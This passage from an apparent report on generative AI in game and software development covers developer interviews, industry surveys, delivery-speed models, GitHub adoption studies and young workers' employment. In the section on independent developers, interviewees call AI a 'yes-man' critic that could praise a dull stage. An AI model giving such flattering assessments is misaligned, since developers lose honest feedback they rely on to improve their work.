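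Some developers also delegate balance. *Void Balls is Live* describes a small platform game made in ten days, with Claude Code handling the architecture, code and balance. A run lasts about ten minutes, so the developer could play dozens in a day and quickly notice if the balance was wrong. In a long campaign like Panzer Island's, a balance mistake in the first chapter might not show until the fourth.

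Players may also reject a game because of how it was made. GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reports refunds and negative reviews after Big Walk's developers acknowledged using AI. Optima Arch had been open about its AI use since at least July, which may have helped, because people who object to AI could choose not to buy Slotbound. But the two games differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that early disclosure helped.

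### Radoff's levels for games

In Metavert's *Five Levels of Generative AI for Games*, Jon Radoff adapts the driving levels to games. He uses a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of four kinds of creator: studios, modders (people who alter an existing game), players, and the game itself. On the studio scale, a level 0 team builds its own engine and a level 1 team uses a ready-made one. At level 3, generative AI does parts of the work with a person closely involved. At level 4, the AI fully automates at least one kind of creative work, such as turning a text description into a usable 3D model, and at level 5 it combines several kinds into a whole. The scale for the game itself runs from fixed content, through maps generated by rules, to a game that generates new systems for its players.

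Panzer Island and Slotbound are both at about level 3 on the studio scale. On the game's own scale, Panzer Island is at level 0 because its stages are the same for everyone, while Slotbound is near level 1 because its fighters are randomly generated.

Unlike the levels for code, Radoff's studio levels mainly measure how quickly an idea gets onto the screen, and the lowest ones need no AI. None of them depends on playtesting, so a studio could reach level 5 and release a game that no one there had played.

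### What independent developers told researchers

For *A Potential Teammate?*, Panchanadikar and Freeman (2026) interviewed 15 independent developers who had used generative AI in team projects. Thirteen lived in the United States, and 13 made games part-time. Most used ChatGPT, often with an image generator. The interviews ran from April to July 2024, before coding agents were common.

The developers generally regarded AI as a tool rather than a teammate because it had no taste of its own and didn't take the initiative. One said that colleagues come over to talk about a new idea, whereas AI replies only when someone writes to it. AI also didn't know the team's standards or private vocabulary, and some developers trusted human colleagues more because they had a relationship with them. Participants wanted AI to take notes and track tasks, to offer rough ideas for people to improve, or to do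 routine technical work. One called this last role a "line developer", who makes small pieces for a person to put together.

Some of these complaints are now weaker. An agent can read a whole project and its style guides, as the AI tools did for Panzer Island. It can therefore follow a team's standards if somebody writes them down, though that doesn't make it a colleague who cares how the game turns out.

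Interview participants also discussed how sharing the authorship of a game helps hold a small team together, and how AI output could feel foreign to the team's vision. They were more comfortable using AI for placeholders and early sketches, with people making the final decisions.

*A Dual Role Collision* (Panchanadikar, Hu and Freeman, 2026) used 16 interviews to study what happens when developers get both practical help and encouragement from AI. Recruitment took place in the same online forums and over the same months as for the other study, so the two probably share most of their participants and shouldn't be counted as 31 separate opinions. Independent developers often learn by failing, discussing why, and criticising one another's games. Participants worried that AI lets people skip this. One feared that users would think they were mastering a skill when they weren't. Another said that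 the image generator Midjourney makes attractive pictures but can't work out why a suit of armour should have a particular motif.

They also doubted AI as a critic, and one said it was "like a yes-man". This is a serious weakness in a playtester, since a developer who is told that a dull stage is exciting has less reason to fix it. Credit was a problem for individuals too, because a developer who relies heavily on AI may not know how much of a good result reflects their own ability. A beginner's first small games also become weaker evidence of skill.

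Many of these were worries about what might happen. The researchers didn't measure anyone's skills or interview developers who avoided AI. The Trio trial gives better support for the concern about learning, because programmers in it learned less when they had an assistant.

### Use and attitudes across the industry

GDC (2026), which runs the Game Developers Conference, surveyed more than 2,300 people in the game industry and found that 36% used generative AI at work. The share was 30% at game studios and 58% at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) reports that 81% of these users used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for help with code, 35% for prototypes, 22% for testing or debugging, and 19% for making assets such as images. So only about 17% of all respondents (47% of 36%) used it for code, although many respondents weren't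 programmers.

Most people in the creative and technical professions thought generative AI was bad for the industry.

| Profession | Share who see a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Visual and technical art | 64% |
| Game design and narrative | 63% |
| Game programming | 59% |
| All respondents | 52% |

Only 7% of all respondents saw a positive effect, compared with 19% of both executives and people in business roles. Programmers were nearly as negative as artists, so the opposition isn't only about AI-generated pictures. More than 1,600 people explained how they decide whether to use AI, and about 30% of them rejected it for any purpose, mainly because of where its training data comes from, its energy use and the threat to jobs. GDC sorted these answers with an AI tool, so the share is approximate. Other respondents distinguished between using AI while making a game and putting its output in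 the game. One solo developer couldn't compete without some AI but wrote, "I refuse to use any AI output as in-game assets."

GDC reports that the negative share rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. According to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*, the latest survey avoids year-on-year comparisons because it differed so much from earlier ones, though GDC still makes this one. The redesign brought in more marketers and executives, and people in business roles tend to view AI more favourably. That should have lowered the negative share, so the rise is probably real, even if its size is uncertain. Respondents answered in November and early December 2025, almost a year before Slotbound went on sale.

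## Output, jobs and hiring as delegation rises

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the work of making software. The rest is understanding requirements, review, debugging, meetings and documentation, so an agent that halves the time developers spend writing code doesn't double the number of features their company releases.

### How much faster delivery can get

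Let s be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster it makes that share. The whole job then takes 1 − s + s/k of its former time, so delivery speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If writing code takes 30% of development time and AI halves that, development speeds up by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18. If AI removes that 30% entirely, the factor is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If coding takes 25% or 35% of the time instead, the maximum speedups are about 1.33 and 1.54.

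Suppose a feature takes ten days of work: three to decide and specify what it should do, three to write and test the code, two to review it, and two to release it and deal with whatever breaks. If an agent cut the writing and testing to zero days, the feature would take seven days. But if the agent's changes were so large that review took four days instead of two, the total would be nine days, which is only 1.11 times as fast as before. With three extra days of review, the feature would take ten days again.

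Higher levels of delegation are meant to shorten the other steps too. If agents also take over the review, as they mostly did on OpenAI's team, the feature takes five days and delivery is twice as fast. If they handle the release as well, only the three days of specification remain, and delivery is 3.3 times as fast. The specification would probably take longer than three days, though, because it has to be more precise when nobody reads the code.

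### Code and releases on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code ends up in released software. They combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a less reliable comparison because many of them may use AI privately.

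The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier average. "Supervised agents" work alongside the developer, while "remote agents" work alone and return a pull request.

| Output | Completion | Supervised agents | Remote agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
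| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Developers with supervised agents therefore changed more than eight times as much code but published only 1.2 times as many releases. Agents tend to write longer code, which inflates the first row, but the increase also shrinks steeply between commits and releases.

People often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could exaggerate all these gains. To check this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from subscribing to GitHub Pro and a 23% increase from adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines. Docker may have caused some of that increase, so the error from timing is probably less than 23%, which is far below the 109% gain for supervised agents.

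The 20% figure for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who used Codex or Copilot's supervised agent. There is good evidence that code grew far more than releases, but the 20% could easily change with the mix of tools.

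### Why more code runs into a ceiling

Demirer, Musolff and Yang also fitted a model in which each stage, from lines of code to releases, combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, a measure of how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, a stage needs both in fixed proportions, so extra code would not raise output without extra review.

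With their estimates, and with human effort at the later stages held constant, multiplying the output of one stage by A multiplies the output of the next by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Completion multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a 9.1% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so completion already provides nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

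This ceiling is lower than the 43% in the simpler calculation because, in the model, developers can't shift the time they save to reviewing and releasing, though in practice they can shift some of it. The measured 20% for supervised agents is about twice the model's ceiling, which suggests that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising a change for its reviewer. The results for files, commits and pull requests support the same conclusion and are more precise.

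### More apps but no more use

The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's Play Store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. But in all three stores, the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

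Demirer, Musolff and Yang conclude that the extra apps aren't giving people better matches for their tastes. That goes too far, because the number of apps that reach ten ratings can rise even when the share falls. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings. The flat totals make a large benefit unlikely so far, but the researchers can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have too little time to find them. App stores also leave out the software that companies build for themselves.

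### Speed and stability inside companies

Company data show work backing up at code review. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but their pull requests were 154% larger and reviews took 91% longer. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* adds that organisation-wide delivery measures stayed flat.

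More recent figures are a little better. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for software teams, analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026 in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). It found that builds of the main version were succeeding more often after a five-year low, and that teams were repairing broken ones sooner. The daily number of active runs on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, had risen 40% since the first quarter. But most teams hadn't sped up delivery to the same extent, so unfinished work was piling up.

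Using AI to help with code review doesn't seem to clear the backlog of reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers asked about their use of AI for review had used it to understand pull requests or guide their reading. The researchers tested whether developers who used AI this way had less difficulty with the volume of reviews, and the results don't support the idea that it solves the problem. One developer described facing "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". Developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use AI, so this comparison could hide some benefit.

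DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys developers about speed and stability. In its 2024 survey, AI use was associated with slower delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use was associated with higher throughput (changes reach users faster or more often) but still with more instability (more releases fail or need repair). Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed had improved before stability.

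Suppose a team made 100 releases a year and 5% failed. With AI, it makes 120 and 6% fail, so successful releases rise by about 19% and failures by 44%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a failure costs (c in the cost rule), so the same result might be acceptable for a photo app but not for a bank. The survey can't show that AI caused either change. The report, as quoted by RedMonk (2025), compares what people in otherwise similar circumstances say about their work when some use AI more than others.

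DORA followed this with a report on return on investment in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA advises companies to expect productivity to dip for one to three months before it rises. A company that measures its output in the second month could therefore give up too early, but the promise of a later gain can also be used to excuse a tool that isn't working.

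Some companies are spending money on the steps after code is written. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled. If the share of faulty changes stays the same, the number of faulty changes also more than doubles. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo releases, and automated more of its maintenance.

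### When AI takes several steps in a row

The delivery calculation treats each step separately, but an agent often does several steps before a person looks at any of them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by modelling production as a sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand, do it with AI's help, or leave it to AI as part of a "chain" of adjoining steps.

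The password reset includes three steps: writing the code, adding a table to the database, and writing the tests. Suppose a person needs 12 minutes to brief the AI and check its work on any one step, but can add the table by hand in 10. Considered alone, the table is faster to add by hand. If the person does that and delegates the other two steps, and the AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time and retries after a failure, each delegated step takes 12/0.9 minutes on average, and the total is about 37 minutes.

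Suppose instead that the AI does all three steps, and the person briefs it once and checks only the final result. Each attempt takes 20 minutes. All three steps succeed 73% of the time (0.9³), so with retries the chain takes about 27 minutes (20/0.73). The person should hand over the table after all, because doing it by hand would interrupt the chain and add a second check. In the theory, this is how AI can end up doing steps that people do better.

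The conclusion depends on reliability. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the chain succeeds 34% of the time and takes 58 minutes, compared with 44 for the mixed approach. In this example, the chain becomes the better choice when each step succeeds about 79% of the time. Raising the step success rate from 70% to 75% saves about two minutes, while raising it from 80% to 85% saves more than six. So a company might see little benefit from several better models and then a large benefit from the next, once it reorganises the work around chains.

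The position of the steps matters as well as their number. Three consecutive steps that suit AI can share one check, but they need a check each if meetings and approvals separate them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues report that, as this predicts, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. Shared checks may not be the cause, since neighbouring steps are often similar and may suit AI for the same reasons.

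### Different work or fewer jobs

There is good evidence that developers' duties have changed. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 48% of frequent AI users reported making more commits, compared with 8% of other developers, and 57% reported writing more test cases, compared with 25%. Three-quarters of the frequent users said they did not spend more time writing code. One described spending "more time evaluating its behavior and design". Another complained that colleagues save time by generating code and documents that others have to correct.

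Managers' work has changed too. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Because models improved over that year, the fall may partly reflect higher expectations or fading memories of how long the work took by hand. METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed.

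Whether these changes reduce the number of jobs is disputed, and theory doesn't settle it. If AI removes 30% of the work in each feature, a company can build the same features with 30% fewer people. But if cheaper software leads customers to want 43% more features, the company needs as many people as before, and if they want even more, it has to hire.

Pay can also move differently from employment. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose jobs were much alike 40 years ago but developed differently as computers took over routine tasks. In earlier work, they argue that automating the simple parts of a job can raise its pay while reducing employment, because the remaining work takes more expertise. Automating the expert parts can lower pay. The effect on programmers may therefore depend on whether agents take over mostly routine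 coding or also design and diagnosis.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the first group had fallen by 13% relative to the second, even after the researchers controlled for shocks that hit whole firms. Sivan, in *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*, cites a 20% fall in employment among software developers of that age from October 2022 to July 2025, but this figure is not relative to a comparison group.

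The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

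After 2022, a gap in the hiring of young workers opened between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Companies mostly weren't dismissing young workers, who became less likely to leave their jobs, and that drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also attributes a shortfall in jobs to people never being hired, but it covers all white-collar work and isn't evidence about programmers.

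How people use AI seems to matter for young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where it mostly helps them work or learn. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but did not consistently fall in the second. This distinction loosely resembles the one between role reversal and advice, although the data describe whole occupations, not how any particular employer uses AI.

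### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't estimate what AI caused. They adjusted for several other possible explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) |
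|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Adjusting for interest rates changes the results very little. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on pre-2020 data and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies. Timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

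Another possible explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen to about 17 points below its starting level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole decline.

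The results also barely change when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and change only a little when they leave out technology firms. This is good evidence that the general pattern isn't just the result of a slump in the technology industry, but it can't explain the fall among young programmers, because the test excludes them. Over-hiring, interest rates and a 2022 tax change that stopped US companies from deducting software development costs immediately could all have affected programmers more than other workers. These factors and AI may all have contributed to the 20% fall, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

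Adjusting for education weakens the result most. If a degree mainly reflects knowledge that AI can replace, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, so the larger estimate is better. The smaller estimate is better if graduates had separate problems, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's records but by only 2.2 points in a national survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. ADP's sample has few very small firms, and the main analysis follows only companies that existed throughout, so it would miss young people who found work at start-ups. A useful next study would compare hiring of junior programmers at software companies that delegate most of their coding with hiring at similar companies that don't. It would need care,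 since a company that plans to hire fewer juniors has more reason to adopt agents.
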